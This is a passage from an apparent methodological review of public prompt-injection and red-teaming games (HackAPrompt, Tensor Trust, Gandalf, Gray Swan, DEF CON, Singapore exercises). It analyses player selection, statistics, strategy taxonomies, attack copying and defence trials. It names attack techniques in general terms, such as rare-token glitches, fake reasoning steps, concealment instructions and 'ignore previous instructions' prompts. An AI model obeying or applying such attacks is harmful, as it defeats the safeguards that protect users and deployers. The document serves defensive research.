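People who play for fun don't always try to win. Schulhoff and colleagues found that some participants entered random words or characters, apparently to see how the system would respond, and that some entered the same prompt repeatedly. Some Tensor Trust players swore at the model when a strong defence frustrated them. Such messages count as failed attacks in the log, which lowers the success rate without showing that any defence worked.

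### Prizes and real attackers

Schulhoff and colleagues write that they offered valuable prizes to motivate competitors and to simulate real attacks closely. Prizes probably help in one respect. A thief who expects a large payoff will keep trying after the first failure, and so will a player who could win $5,000, whereas a casual visitor may leave.

A real attacker also has to consider the effort, expense and risk of an attack. Suppose an attack has probability *p* of working and bringing a gain *G*. Sending it takes time and money worth *c*, and there is a probability *q* of being caught and suffering a loss *L*. On average, the attack is worth sending if *pG* is greater than *c* + *qL*. A contest player has the owner's permission, so *L* is close to zero, and *c* is a little time and perhaps a small fee. Players can therefore make thousands of attempts that will almost certainly fail. This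 makes contest play a better model of an anonymous spammer, who can send another email for almost nothing, than of an employee who tries to trick a company's internal assistant and might be dismissed over a few strange messages.

Players also have different goals from criminals. A criminal gains nothing from saving a token or from being first to break a model, and has no reason to invent a new attack while an old one still works. The Tensor Trust players who reused old attacks on weak accounts were arguably acting more like criminals than the players who invented new ones. Toyer and colleagues changed the rules to discourage this reuse because they wanted more varied attacks. The change made sense for finding weaknesses, but it made the log less useful for predicting what criminals would do.

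Contest players may also know more than a real attacker would. HackAPrompt players saw the full template. In Gray Swan's second competition, players could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues say this is more than an attacker usually knows, and they present their success rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, not as estimates of how often real attacks occur.

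Calling these rates an "upper bound" overstates the case, because although the extra information should raise them, other features of the competition lower them. The rates average over participants with very different levels of skill, and a specialist might succeed far more often than the average player. Attackers could also put more effort into a target worth millions than participants put into three weeks of competing for a share of $40,000. The concealment rule leaves some harmful actions out of the count.

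Gray Swan's 2026 bug bounty is closer to real conditions in one respect because its targets are in commercial use. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by one of the sponsors, calls the bounty the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far. But participants still have permission to attack, and they earn money by reporting flaws rather than exploiting them. To test whether such incentives produce realistic attacks, researchers would need to compare a contest's log with attacks recorded against live products. Schulhoff and colleagues instead base their claim of realism on the design of their contest.

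## Who plays, and how much each player contributes

A game's log depends on who plays as well as on what the prizes reward. People must hear of the game, decide to enter, and keep playing after their first failures. In most games they also choose which models and tasks to attack. Each of these steps can cause selection bias. Who enters limits what researchers can conclude about people in general, who keeps playing affects success rates and trends, and which targets players choose affects comparisons between models.

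### Who enters

Organisers tend to recruit people who already follow AI or computer security. HackAPrompt's organisers held office hours on Learn Prompting's chat server, which had more than 20,000 members, so many entrants had probably read about prompt injection before they played. Schulhoff and colleagues count players from more than 50 countries, but nobody can sort the anonymous practice log by country.

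Even less information is available about the players of other games. Chen and colleagues describe Tensor Trust's players only as self-selected people with an interest in AI. Dziemian and colleagues say that the 464 participants in Gray Swan's second competition had varying experience of red teaming, but do not report their countries, languages or occupations.

Success rates from such players don't measure how easily an ordinary customer would break the same model. Who enters can also make an attack seem more natural to try than it is. Dziemian and colleagues found that nine players won with very similar attacks, but point out that the players may all have known the same techniques beforehand.

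Some organisers have tried to recruit more widely. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reviews several public exercises, including a 2024 pilot for NIST, the US standards institute, that was open to any US resident aged 18 or over. That is a much wider group than the followers of a prompt-hacking course, but the participants were still not a random sample, because they had to hear of the pilot and want to take part.

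### Who stays

In Tensor Trust, a result can depend heavily on whether players who leave are counted. Chen and colleagues followed 12,531 cases in which a new type of attack broke into an account. The owner was active in the game during the next week in only 27% of them. Owners changed their defence after 21% of all these break-ins, but after 78% of those where the owner came back.

Both figures are correct. The 78% is about what active players do after a break-in, and the 21% measures how often a break-in leads to a repair. A company that hopes to make accounts safer by showing customers the attacks against them should worry about the customers who never look. But 21% would be a poor forecast for a bank, because its customers risk real money instead of game money.

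Differences in how long players persist also distort trends. In Gandalf, some players drop out between levels, so comparing an early level with a late one partly means comparing different groups of people.

### What they attack: DEF CON 2023

The Generative Red Team Challenge, held at DEF CON in Las Vegas in August 2023, shows how unevenly players choose their tasks. SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence organised it, and Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, count 2,244 users, 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, 2,702 of which the graders accepted. (Some averages in the slides don't match these totals. They give 3.82 conversations per user, for example, but the totals work out at 7.8.)

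About 2,500 people queued before the doors opened on the first day. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 US states, who made up roughly a tenth of the players. This changed who took part, but the slides don't compare the students' results with other players' results, so they don't show whether the students found different failures.

The most popular of the 21 tasks, extracting a hidden credit card number, drew 2,350 conversations. The least popular, showing that a model treated similar questions about majority and minority groups inconsistently, drew 191. Only 414 conversations, or 2.4%, were about finding harmful behaviour that the model showed in another language but not in English. The credit card task may have been popular because it appealed to hackers, or because players saw it first, since it heads the organisers' list.

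Players' choices of task affect the overall results. According to ITPro Today, graders accepted 76% of submissions showing faulty maths and 45% of those showing legal misinformation. The overall acceptance rate is an average of the rates for each task, weighted by the number of submissions. If more players had chosen law over maths, the overall rate would probably have been lower, even with the same models.

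### Players from several countries: Singapore

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran a multi-country exercise with Humane Intelligence in late 2024. Players looked for cultural bias in four models, in English and in regional languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes two groups of players. In the first, 54 invited experts from nine countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, met in Singapore and played for half a day. The six from Japan came from universities and research institutes, according to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024). The second group was 308 people from seven countries, who could play online at any time over 12 days.

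The graders accepted 1,335 of the experts' 2,209 submissions (60%) and 1,887 of the online players' 3,104 (61%). As on HackAPrompt's leaderboard, the acceptance rate mainly measures how well players judged their own finds before submitting them, so the similar rates don't show that the groups were equally good at finding bias. The experts averaged about 25 accepted submissions each, compared with six for the online players, but this gap may be due to the supervised session as much as to expertise.

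The mix of players changed what the exercise counted as a failure. In workshops before the event, participants from each country chose the kinds of bias that concerned them most. Indian participants added caste to the list, and South Korean participants added physical appearance. DEF CON had included a task on demographic stereotypes, but players can only report stereotypes they recognise.

Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the accepted submissions. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards may be weaker outside English, but acknowledges that the players' language skills influenced the figure. The figure also doesn't account for how many attempts players made in each language. If they also made 69.4% of their attempts in regional languages, the safeguards could have been equally strong in English and regional languages. In some countries, players found it easier to get harmful replies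 in English, according to IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025).

A second exercise, in January 2026, allowed a better comparison. More than 80 invited players from 14 countries tried to extract hidden information from simulated apps. The partner institutes nominated people who were proficient in both English and a regional language, and all of them received training first. Each player had the same seven challenges in both languages. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives success rates per attempt for four broad types of attack:

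| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding intent through differences between languages | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| Exploiting how the app processes characters and symbols | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| Using social or cultural norms | 37.56% | 26.26% |
| Reframing the task so the app neglects its rules | 46.28% | 47.25% |

Attacks in regional languages did much better in one row and somewhat better in another, but worse when they relied on social or cultural norms. Because the same people attacked in both languages, differences in skill between English speakers and others can't explain the gaps. Practice could explain part of the gaps, since a player who had solved a challenge in one language knew what to try in the other. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a participant who took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to get an app's secret in English,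 but got it immediately in Khmer. If the participant played the English version first, the Khmer result partly reflects practice in English.

Some weaknesses were specific to one language. Vietnamese players found a weakness that let them finish their easy challenges within 30 minutes, but they had much less success when they tried Vietnamese prompts on apps set up for other regional languages.

### A few people write most of the data

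In Gray Swan's second competition, the top 50 participants made about 88% of the 271,588 attempts, an average of roughly 4,800 each. The other 414 averaged about 79.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. The top 50 accounted for about 88% of the successes and a similar share of the attempts. If these were the same 50 people, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else and differed in how much they played. But if the researchers ranked participants separately for attempts and successes, the figures don't show how often the top participants succeeded per attempt.

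Players also contributed unevenly to Tensor Trust. Its log contains 5,329 accounts, 3,244 of which attacked other players, making 415,644 attacks in total. The average is 128 attacks per attacker, but probably few players were close to it. Chen and colleagues found that when players received an attack that was new to them, 46% of the time they had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week, and 44% of the time they had made none.

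A time limit makes contributions more equal. In DEF CON's 50-minute sessions, the three winners made only 72 of the 6,384 submissions, or about 1%. The number of users there may not equal the number of people, because the organisers evidently scored each of the Stanford student's five entries separately. In Tensor Trust, one person could run two accounts, so Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis without 637 cases where this might have happened.

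When a few people write most of the data, their habits can look like general facts about models. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks. The largest was the 63 written by one Gray Swan participant, and three of the other groups also came from one person each. Their ranking of attack strategies has a similar problem, because some participants used one strategy repeatedly. The researchers acknowledge this but did not adjust the data because they saw no clearly right way to do so.

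### How much information repeated attempts add

A thousand attempts by one person provide less information about a success rate than one attempt each by a thousand people. One person's attempts share that person's skill and favourite techniques, and often much of their wording. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of attempts per player, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of two attempts by the same player. If ρ is 0, the attempts are independent and the design effect is 1. If ρ is 1, all of a player's attempts have the same result and the design effect is *m*, so each player provides only one observation.

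The formula comes from adding up variances. If each attempt is scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each score has variance σ², then the total of a player's *m* independent attempts has variance mσ². A correlation of ρ between attempts adds ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance becomes mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ], the independent variance multiplied by the design effect. The margin of error is proportional to the square root of the variance, so it is multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

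Dziemian and colleagues report that attacks on tool-using agents succeeded in 4.82% of attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96%, or ± 0.14 percentage points. The standard formula gives this margin for about 90,000 independent attempts:

1.96 × √(0.0482 × 0.9518 / 90,000) ≈ 0.0014

If all 464 participants made an equal share of these 90,000 attempts, about 194 each, and ρ was 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 193 × 0.05, or about 10.7. The margin would widen by the square root of that, about 3.3 times, from ± 0.14 to ± 0.46 points. The 90,000 attempts would give about as much precision as 8,500 independent ones.

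Unequal contributions widen the margin further. In that case, *m* should be an average weighted by each player's number of attempts (the sum of the squared contributions divided by the total). If 50 people made 88% of the tool-use attempts, and attempts were split equally within that group and among the remaining players, *m* would be about 1,400. With the same ρ, the design effect would be about 71 and the margin about ±1.2 points, giving an interval from 3.6% to 6.0%.

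The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. Anyone with the full log could estimate the real value, which might differ between tasks. But even when the correlation is small, one player's attempts are together never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, which is 20 when ρ is 0.05. To estimate a success rate more precisely, an organiser should therefore recruit more players rather than encourage existing ones to play more.

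These wider margins apply to predictions about new players from a similar pool. The 4.82% needs no margin for sampling error as a description of the competition itself, because the log contains every attempt.

### Remedies

Hiding the models' names stops players from choosing a target by reputation. Gray Swan (2025) reports that its first competition kept its 22 models anonymous. The second also hid the names, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relationship in it between how often attacks on a model succeeded and how many people attacked it. They conclude that the differences in success rate reflect the models rather than uneven attention from players.

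The large differences between models are probably real, but counting attackers is a weak way to check this when some made 60 times as many attempts as others. Participants could also notice which anonymous model was easiest to break and concentrate on it. IMDA used codenames in 2024 but gave each country only three of the four models, based partly on language support, so an apparent difference between two models could be due to differences between countries. A stronger design would assign models to players at random and require the same number of attempts on each.

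Researchers can also calculate each player's success rate first and then average across players. Suppose an expert makes 900 attempts and succeeds in 90 of them, while ten beginners make ten attempts each and succeed once between them. The success rate per attempt is 9.1%, but the average across players is 1.8%. The choice of method made less difference in Tensor Trust. Owners who returned after a break-in changed their defence in 78% of cases, or 74% when Chen and colleagues averaged within players first. They used the same type of attack on someone else in 45% of cases, or 39% when averaged within players first. The drawback of averaging this way is that a person who plays once and leaves counts as much as one who plays for a month, although a single attempt can only give a success rate of 0% or 100%.

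Clustered standard errors leave the average unchanged but widen its margin of error to allow for similar attempts. Chen and colleagues cluster by the player who received an attack and by the attack's text, because players copy from one another. They also estimated that after owners changed a defence, the type of attack that had beaten it became 24.5 points less successful against them, relative to other accounts. To see how much this estimate varied, they repeatedly resampled whole players, or whole families of similar attacks, instead of using clustered standard errors. The interval was 14.2 to 34.2 points when they resampled players and 13.3 to 36.2 when they resampled families. Five players carried 28% of the weight in the estimate, but leaving out any one of them barely changed it.

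All these calculations require a player ID, so researchers can't apply them to HackAPrompt's practice log. The calculations also can't correct for people who never entered. To address that, an organiser could recruit a comparison group of known composition and give it the same tasks, models and time as the public players, as some researchers have done for Turing tests. IMDA's two groups in 2024 come close to this design, but they differed in setting, time and countries as well as expertise. If organisers recorded players' languages and experience, researchers could also reweight the results to match another population, though only on those traits.

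### Finding a weakness and estimating a rate

Organisers can reply that a search for weaknesses doesn't need a representative sample. One successful attack by any player disproves the claim that a model never reveals a secret. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2024) includes a related lesson, that red teaming is not safety benchmarking. Skilled and obsessive players are an advantage in such a search, and it would be a mistake to turn them away to make the sample more typical.

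The reply is right about individual weaknesses, but it doesn't justify using the same log to estimate how often a model fails. A developer deciding which weakness to fix first usually needs some idea of how common each one is. Comparing two models is easier, because the players don't have to represent anyone else as long as similar people put similar effort into attacking both.

*To Err is AI* (2024) describes DEF CON's 2024 event, where 495 hackers evaluated OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The event asked for more than isolated failures, and a panel from the model's safety programme paid participants who showed that OLMo's public documentation needed to disclose more. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this focus on process and rigour a step in the right direction.

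Even a pure search for weaknesses depends on who takes part, because players can only find what they know how to look for. Players in the 2026 Singapore exercise would probably have missed the Vietnamese weakness if none of them had spoken Vietnamese. An organiser who wants to find as many failures as possible should therefore recruit people with different languages and skills, even if the group doesn't resemble any real population.

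## What strategies players found and how they spread

Researchers who count the attempts in a game's log can overestimate how many different attacks people have found, because players copy one another. Players pick up attacks from websites, teammates and, in Tensor Trust, the attacks other players send them. To learn what people invent, researchers have to group the attempts by strategy and work out which are copies.

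### Three lists of strategies

Schulhoff and colleagues compiled a list of 29 techniques for HackAPrompt. They took most of them from earlier papers, merged duplicates and added new ones seen in the contest. They then gave GPT-4 the definitions and had it classify 1,000 of the contest's prompts.

Toyer and colleagues looked for strategies by running latent Dirichlet allocation on 3,912 successful attacks from Tensor Trust. This statistical method finds groups of words ("topics") that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each text belongs to each topic. The researchers read ten examples from each of the 41 resulting topics, dropped the topics with no clear strategy and merged similar ones, leaving 16.

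Language models did most of the sorting of strategies from Gray Swan's second competition. One model described up to eight strategies in every submission, producing more than 150,000 descriptions. Software grouped these by meaning into nearly 1,000 clusters. Models then summarised the clusters and cut the summaries down to a short list, which Dziemian and colleagues edited by hand. Their appendix mentions 25 strategies, but its table lists 27.

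| Dataset | Attacks labelled | Origin of the categories | Categories | Most common | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | 1,000 prompts | Earlier papers and the contest | 29 | Unclear (see below) | Schulhoff and colleagues |
| Tensor Trust | 3,912 successful attacks | Topic model, then hand merging | 16 | Asking directly (374) | Toyer and colleagues |
| Gray Swan, second competition | 271,588 attempts | Language models, then hand editing | 27 | Arguing that the action is justified (138,511) | Dziemian and colleagues |

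All three lists include role-play or fiction, text disguised by encoding, and instructions about how the reply should begin or what it should contain. Players also combine strategies. The Gray Swan attempts have four labels each on average, and almost every HackAPrompt prompt that GPT-4 classified included at least one plain instruction, whatever other techniques it used.

The totals of 29, 16 and 27 are a poor guide to which game produced the most variety, because they depend on how finely the researchers divided the attacks. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) surveyed 20 public datasets of prompt injections and found no standard set of categories. They also collected 44 earlier classification schemes, which had 1,488 categories in total. Their own scheme sorts attacks by which part of the text the attacker changes while still requesting the same thing: the command itself, its apparent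 source, how easily a filter can read it, the reason given for complying, the situation the model is told it is in, or the form of the reply. These six classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques, so the same attacks could count as 6 kinds or 131.

### Where the labels are unreliable

GPT-4's labels matched the HackAPrompt researchers' labels only about 75% of the time. The paper is also inconsistent about which technique was most common after plain instructions. The text lists attacks that tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, while a figure caption lists attacks that add a further request to them. Because about a quarter of the labels are in doubt, the ranking of techniques with similar counts is unreliable.

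Toyer and colleagues call their own counts "very rough estimates". The 16 counts add up to 1,839, so more than half of the 3,912 attacks have no strategy label. One likely reason is that the researchers assigned an attack to a topic only if the method gave that topic a probability of at least 0.5. An attack that mixed three strategies equally would be below 0.5 for all three, and they also found that players often mixed strategies. The sample contains only successful attacks, so the counts don't measure how often each strategy failed.

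The Gray Swan labels cover failed attempts too, but they don't distinguish well between successful attempts and failed ones. The success rate per attempt was 3.2% overall and between 3.0% and 4.3% for 24 of the 27 strategies. The top strategy, at 4.3%, was to insert fake reasoning steps for the agent to take as its own. But the average attempt has four labels, so a success raises the rates of several strategies at once, including any that contributed nothing. Only redefining words, switching languages and appealing to emotion did clearly worse. The last two had fewer than 2,000 attempts each, so a few unskilled players could have pulled their rates down.

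Language models can apply a clear classification scheme consistently. Damianakis and Psounis had a model label thousands of attacks, and Damianakis labeled 300 of the same attacks without seeing the model's labels. Agreement was 0.97 for the six classes and 0.92 for the techniques, where 1 is perfect. Damianakis had helped devise the scheme, so this shows that the model followed it as intended, but someone else might divide the attacks differently.

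### How many attacks are really different

Researchers can also count different attacks by looking for duplicates, without identifying any strategies. Chen and colleagues did this with the fuller Tensor Trust log. Its 563,349 attack records, which include players' tests against their own defences, contain 271,378 distinct texts, ignoring differences in capitalisation and spacing.

Many of these texts are edited versions of one another, so the researchers grouped them into families. They broke each text into overlapping runs of five characters and measured the similarity of two texts as

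similarity = runs found in both texts / runs found in either text

They took the texts in order of first appearance and assigned each to the family whose first member it most resembled, if the estimated similarity was at least 0.6. Otherwise, the text started a new family. This produced 121,226 families, with an average of 4.6 records each. The largest contained 1,667 different texts.

A research assistant who didn't know how the pairs had been chosen compared 130 pairs of texts, each pair from the same family. All of them read as edited copies, and 98% used the same technique. Of 30 pairs that the rule had separated but a looser cutoff of 0.5 would have put together, all also read as edited copies, and 73% used the same technique. The true number of different attacks is therefore probably well below 121,226. The looser cutoff gives 98,695 families, and a stricter one of 0.8 gives 163,976.

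The usual method, removing exact duplicates, leaves most of this repetition in place. Damianakis and Psounis merged their 20 datasets into 868,374 records and found that 48.8% were exact duplicates. After removing these, they still analysed LLMail-Inject separately because its near-copies would have dominated any count of techniques. Dziemian and colleagues removed a duplicate only if a player had sent it to the same model in the same scenario, so one text tried on ten models still counts as ten attempts.

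### Waves of strategies

The most common strategies in Tensor Trust changed over the nine weeks that Toyer and colleagues tracked them. At first most players simply asked the model for access or for its instructions. Later many switched to a role-play in which the model was a sentient door, and after that to a rare token that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't repeat and that often made it ignore the defence.

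Some of these ideas came from outside the game. A blog post had listed the rare token among several that confused the model, and a post on Twitter had shown that long runs of a repeated character could make it produce unrelated text. Tensor Trust players turned both into attacks. They also copied the useful parts of attacks that had beaten them into their own.

Players can also end up with the same attack without copying each other. In HackAPrompt, several teams found the same two-token prompt for extracting the hidden key. The contest rewarded short prompts, so separate teams had reason to look for one. By contrast, Schulhoff and colleagues credit a single team with discovering that filling ChatGPT's input could cut off its unwanted extra words. Leaderboard scores rose sharply afterward.

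### What players did with the attacks they received

The best evidence on how attacks spread comes from an October 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, who examined whether Tensor Trust players went on to use attacks they had received. The game gave each account's owner a history of these attacks, including the full text, the model's reply, the result and any money lost.

To test whether players copied the attacks they received, Chen and colleagues compared different texts for the same player at the same time. Comparing players who had received an attack with players who hadn't would be misleading, because active players both receive and send more attacks and would seem to be copying even if they never read the history. The researchers took 245,829 cases in which a player received a text for the first time and had not already used it. For each case they drew up to five other texts that had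 been circulating in the previous 24 hours, for a total of 1,220,305 matched texts. Other players had sent these to accounts with the same model and a similar balance, but the player in question had never used them and did not receive them in the next 14 days.

The study then measured how often the player used each text against somebody else within a week:

| What happened to the text | Reused within a week |
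|---|---|
| It broke the player's defence | 10.0% |
| It made the model reveal the access code | 7.4% |
| It was a near-miss | 1.0% |
| It failed | 0.72% |
| It circulated but never reached the player | 0.03% |

Copying was fast. Of the successful attacks that players reused within two weeks, 81% were back in use within a day.

Some texts may simply be better or better known than others, so the researchers also estimated a regression:

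reuse = β × received + γ × log(1 + popularity) + case effect + text effect + error

Here "reuse" is 1 if the player used the text within a week and 0 if not, and "received" is 1 for the text that reached the player and 0 for the matched texts. Popularity is the number of players who had used the text in the previous 24 hours. The case effect controls for everything about the player and the moment, and the text effect controls for whatever makes a text attractive to everyone. β is the extra probability of reuse associated with having received the text. The estimate for successful attacks alone was between 8.8 and 10.0 percentage points, depending on which of these controls were included.

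Near-misses help show what players were responding to, because most were worded like successes but earned the attacker no money. Chen and colleagues compared attacks that players had received, holding the text, defence and sender constant. Players were 7.3 points more likely to reuse a success than a failure, but no more likely to reuse a near-miss than a failure (estimated difference −0.5 points, 95% interval −1.6 to 0.7). When the same attacker followed a near-miss with a successful attack within an hour, players later reused the successful text in 18% of cases and the near-miss in 1.4%.

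Players did learn something from near-misses, though. After receiving one, they were 2.2 points more likely to use a different text from the same family than after a failure, similar to the 2.6-point increase after a success. They seem to have taken the idea from the near-miss and looked for a version that worked.

Almost all the copying came from people who were already attacking. Among players who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week, a successful attack was 17.4 percentage points more likely to be reused than a failed one. Among those who had made none, the difference was 0.4 percentage points. Of the 3,244 people who ever attacked another player, only six made their first attack with a text they had received. Only a third of the cases of reuse included an attack on the original sender, so revenge doesn't explain most of the copying.

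### What the study shows about cause

Chen and colleagues did not randomly assign the attacks players received, so the study can't prove that reading the history caused the copying. The log also doesn't record whether a player opened the history. But several checks make other explanations for the copying less likely.

Players seem to have learned attacks from the history rather than by chatting with their attackers. Chatting should have spread the sender's other attacks too, but players used those texts, which had never reached them, no more often than the matched texts. The timing of reuse also suggests this. Players were 5.6 points more likely to reuse an attack that arrived when they had been active in the past hour than one that arrived at another time. They reused attacks that arrived at other times no more often than matched texts. Excluding reuse within ten minutes, which might be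 one person with two accounts, lowered the estimate for successful attacks only from 8.8 to 7.5 points.

The study can't rule out that an attacker told the victim about a particular attack, or that both saw it outside the game. It also can't separate the effect of losing money from the effect of learning that an attack works, because in Tensor Trust the two nearly always happened together.

The result for successful attacks is much firmer than the result for all received attacks. Averaged over all outcomes, receiving a text raised the probability of reusing it by 0.46 to 2.06 percentage points, depending on the controls.

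### What a strategy's frequency measures

Chen and colleagues examined 300,092 attacks on other players to see how often successful attackers used copied texts. Attackers had received the exact text before first using it in 8.9% of these attacks, but in 23.2% of the 18,817 successful hijacks (attacks that made the model grant access directly). Such texts succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that the attacker was the first in the game to use. Copiers mostly chose texts that had already worked, so their higher success rate doesn't mean they were more skilled.

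The 23.2% describes only the order of events. The history may not have caused all of these successes, since some of the attackers might have found the text elsewhere. But the figure also leaves out edited copies. In another 14.8% of successful hijacks, the attacker had earlier received a related text, and in 13.8% other players had already used the text but the attacker's source is unknown. Only 48.1% used a text that was new to the game, though these texts may have come from a website or been small changes to the attacker's own earlier work.

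A strategy can be common because it works, because many players have seen it, or because one player repeats it. Copying also widens the gap in popularity between strategies. If two are equally effective but one happens to beat more active attackers in the first week, more people will reuse it, and it will look like the more important weakness in the final log.

A single participant can noticeably affect the results in the Gray Swan data. Players framed the task as a simulation or game in 9,263 attempts, roughly 340 of which succeeded. At least 63 of those wins, or 18%, probably came from the participant whose near-identical attacks all used a simulated environment. The rules also influence which strategies appear. In 44% of attempts, players told the agent to act without informing its user, which is unsurprising because the competition required concealment.

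Researchers who want to know what people invent should count how many players found a strategy before receiving it from someone else, and report when each one did. That requires player IDs, timestamps and a record of who received what, all of which are in Tensor Trust's log. Researchers can better judge how effective a strategy is by running one example from each family against the same set of defences, so that popular texts don't count more than rare ones.

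### Repair and copying

Toyer and colleagues expected players to use the attack history to repair their own defences and to try the winning attacks on others. They expected a strategy to spread this way until most active accounts could resist it.

Among owners who returned within a week of a break-in, 32% had changed their defence within an hour, and 15% had already used the same family of attack on someone else. Changing the defence seems to have helped. In the 218 cases where players tried that family of attack on the same account both before and after the change, its success rate fell from 54% to 24%.

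It is less clear how many of the repairs were responses to break-ins, because players often rewrote their defences anyway. The same player was only 3.3 percentage points more likely to change their defence within a day of a break-in than within a day of a failed attack.

In Tensor Trust, repairing a defense protected only one account, but players could copy an attack and use it against many. Most owners didn't return within a week of a break-in, so an attack that active players had learned to stop could still succeed against abandoned accounts. The same imbalance could arise if a security product showed its customers every attack made against them and some of those customers were attackers.

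Chen and colleagues suggest describing the technique to the victim without showing the full text, or releasing the text only after the victim has changed the defence. A product could also let owners test the attack against a new defence without letting them copy it. None of these ideas has been tried in the game. A description might slow repairs and still teach the technique, since players who didn't copy the exact words still went on to use related texts. An experiment could test this by randomly giving some owners the full text and others a summary, then recording how many in each group repaired their defence and how many attacked someone else.

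## Games that test defences

Tensor Trust's log contains tens of thousands of defences, but it doesn't reliably show which were strongest. Players chose which accounts to attack, so an unbroken defence may have been strong or may have faced only beginners. To compare defences fairly, an organiser has to control who attacks each one, or at least make sure that they all face attackers of similar skill and persistence.

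### Gandalf's randomised experiment

From 1 October to 7 November 2024, Lakera ran a special version of Gandalf that Pfister and colleagues designed as a randomised trial, with the defence as the treatment. It drew 15,448 players, who sent 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions. A session is one player's time on one level and ends when the player enters the right password or stops playing. The average player played only 2.3 sessions, so few saw all six levels.

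The software randomly gave each player one of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4) and one of three types of task. The model acted as an open-ended assistant, a program that summarised whatever text the player entered, or a chatbot meant to talk only about wizards. Everyone started with an undefended tutorial level, followed by a level with a weak prompt, usually one sentence telling the model how to behave.

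The next three levels came in random order. One added a word filter, which blocked replies containing the password and screened the player's message for certain words. Another added a checker, which called the same model a second time to look for a leak in the conversation. The remaining one replaced the weak prompt with a strong prompt, a long set of instructions and examples covering the tricks players might try. The final level combined the strong prompt with the extra checks.

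The trial was less tidy than this outline suggests. Lakera showed it to 1% of visitors at first, then 10%, then everyone, and anyone could switch back to the ordinary game. Even when every visitor saw the trial first, only about 30% of prompts went to its levels. On 23 October the researchers changed the odds of each assignment to fill gaps in the data. Until 21 October, a bug put a wrong password beside the right one in the strong prompt for the open-ended task. Pfister and colleagues believe the bug made little difference but did not investigate. It could have made the level harder, since the best teams in the SaTML contest planted false secrets as a defence.

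### The attacker failure rate

Pfister and colleagues measure a defence by its attacker failure rate:

attacker failure rate = attacking sessions that never succeed / all attacking sessions

Suppose ten people attack a chatbot. Three get the password, after 2, 8 and 30 attempts, and the other seven give up after ten attempts each. The attacker failure rate is 7/10, or 70%. The attack success rate per attempt is 3/110, or 2.7%. If the seven had given up after one attempt each, the attacker failure rate would still be 70%, but the success rate per attempt would rise to 3/47, or 6.4%.

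Counting sessions makes sense when an attacker needs only one success, as a password thief does. It also keeps one obsessive player from dominating the result on a level. But a player who gives up counts as a win for the defence, whatever the reason, so a boring level could score better than a secure one. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of working, independently of the others. Players who stop after one attempt will fail 95% of the time, compared with 36% for those who stop after 20 (0.95²⁰) and 8% for those who stop after 50.

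These are the attacker failure rates for the open-ended task:

| Model | Weak prompt | Word filter | Checker | Strong prompt | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21% | 52% | 15% | 82% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 66% | 56% | 88% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 43% | 39% | 93% | 78% |

Some of these numbers can't be accurate measures of how strong the defences were. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, attackers failed less often at the checker level (15%) than at the level before it (21%), even though the checker level used the same weak prompt and added a check. With GPT-4, they failed less often against the combined defence than against the strong prompt alone, even though the combined defence included that prompt. This happened in six of the nine combinations of task and model.

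The more likely explanation is that different people played the later levels, although an extra filter might occasionally give an attacker a useful clue. In a hypothetical game with 50 skilled players and 50 beginners, 45 of the skilled players and five of the beginners pass an early level. The last level stops every beginner and 60% of the skilled players who try it. Of the 50 people who reach it, 18 succeed, so its attacker failure rate is 64%. If all 100 had played it, 20 would have succeeded and the rate would be 80%. The last level looks easier than it is because most of the weaker players have left by then, and those who remain have also had practice.

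Pfister and colleagues randomised the order of the middle levels to make them comparable, but this works fully only for the first middle level each player saw. A player who met the strong prompt first and gave up never reached the word filter or the checker, so the people who played those two had more often beaten a difficult level beforehand. This probably exaggerates the strong prompt's advantage. A stricter comparison would use only each player's first middle level, but the sample would be smaller.

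Pfister and colleagues put more work into the strong prompt than into the checker, and they warn against general conclusions about which type of defence is more secure. They call the checker unexpectedly weak and suggest that one attack could fool the model in both calls, because the same model wrote the reply and checked it.

They also report the average number of attempts by attackers who eventually succeeded. With GPT-3.5 Turbo on the open-ended task, it was 28 against the strong prompt and 42 against the combined defence. Attacker failure rates against the two defences were nearly identical, so the extra checks seem to have made attackers work harder even where they didn't stop more of them. But few people beat the final level, and some of these averages are based on very little data. GPT-4o mini's average for the final summarising level is two attempts.

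### Narrower tasks

The trial's cleanest comparison is between tasks, because the software assigned them before anyone had played. Pfister and colleagues counted the average number of levels each player solved:

| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended assistant | 1.95 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| Wizard chatbot | 1.81 | 1.12 | 1.37 |
| Summariser | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

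With every model, players got furthest against the open-ended assistant and least far against the summariser. These averages include players who dropped out early, so they don't have the selection bias that distorts results from the later levels.

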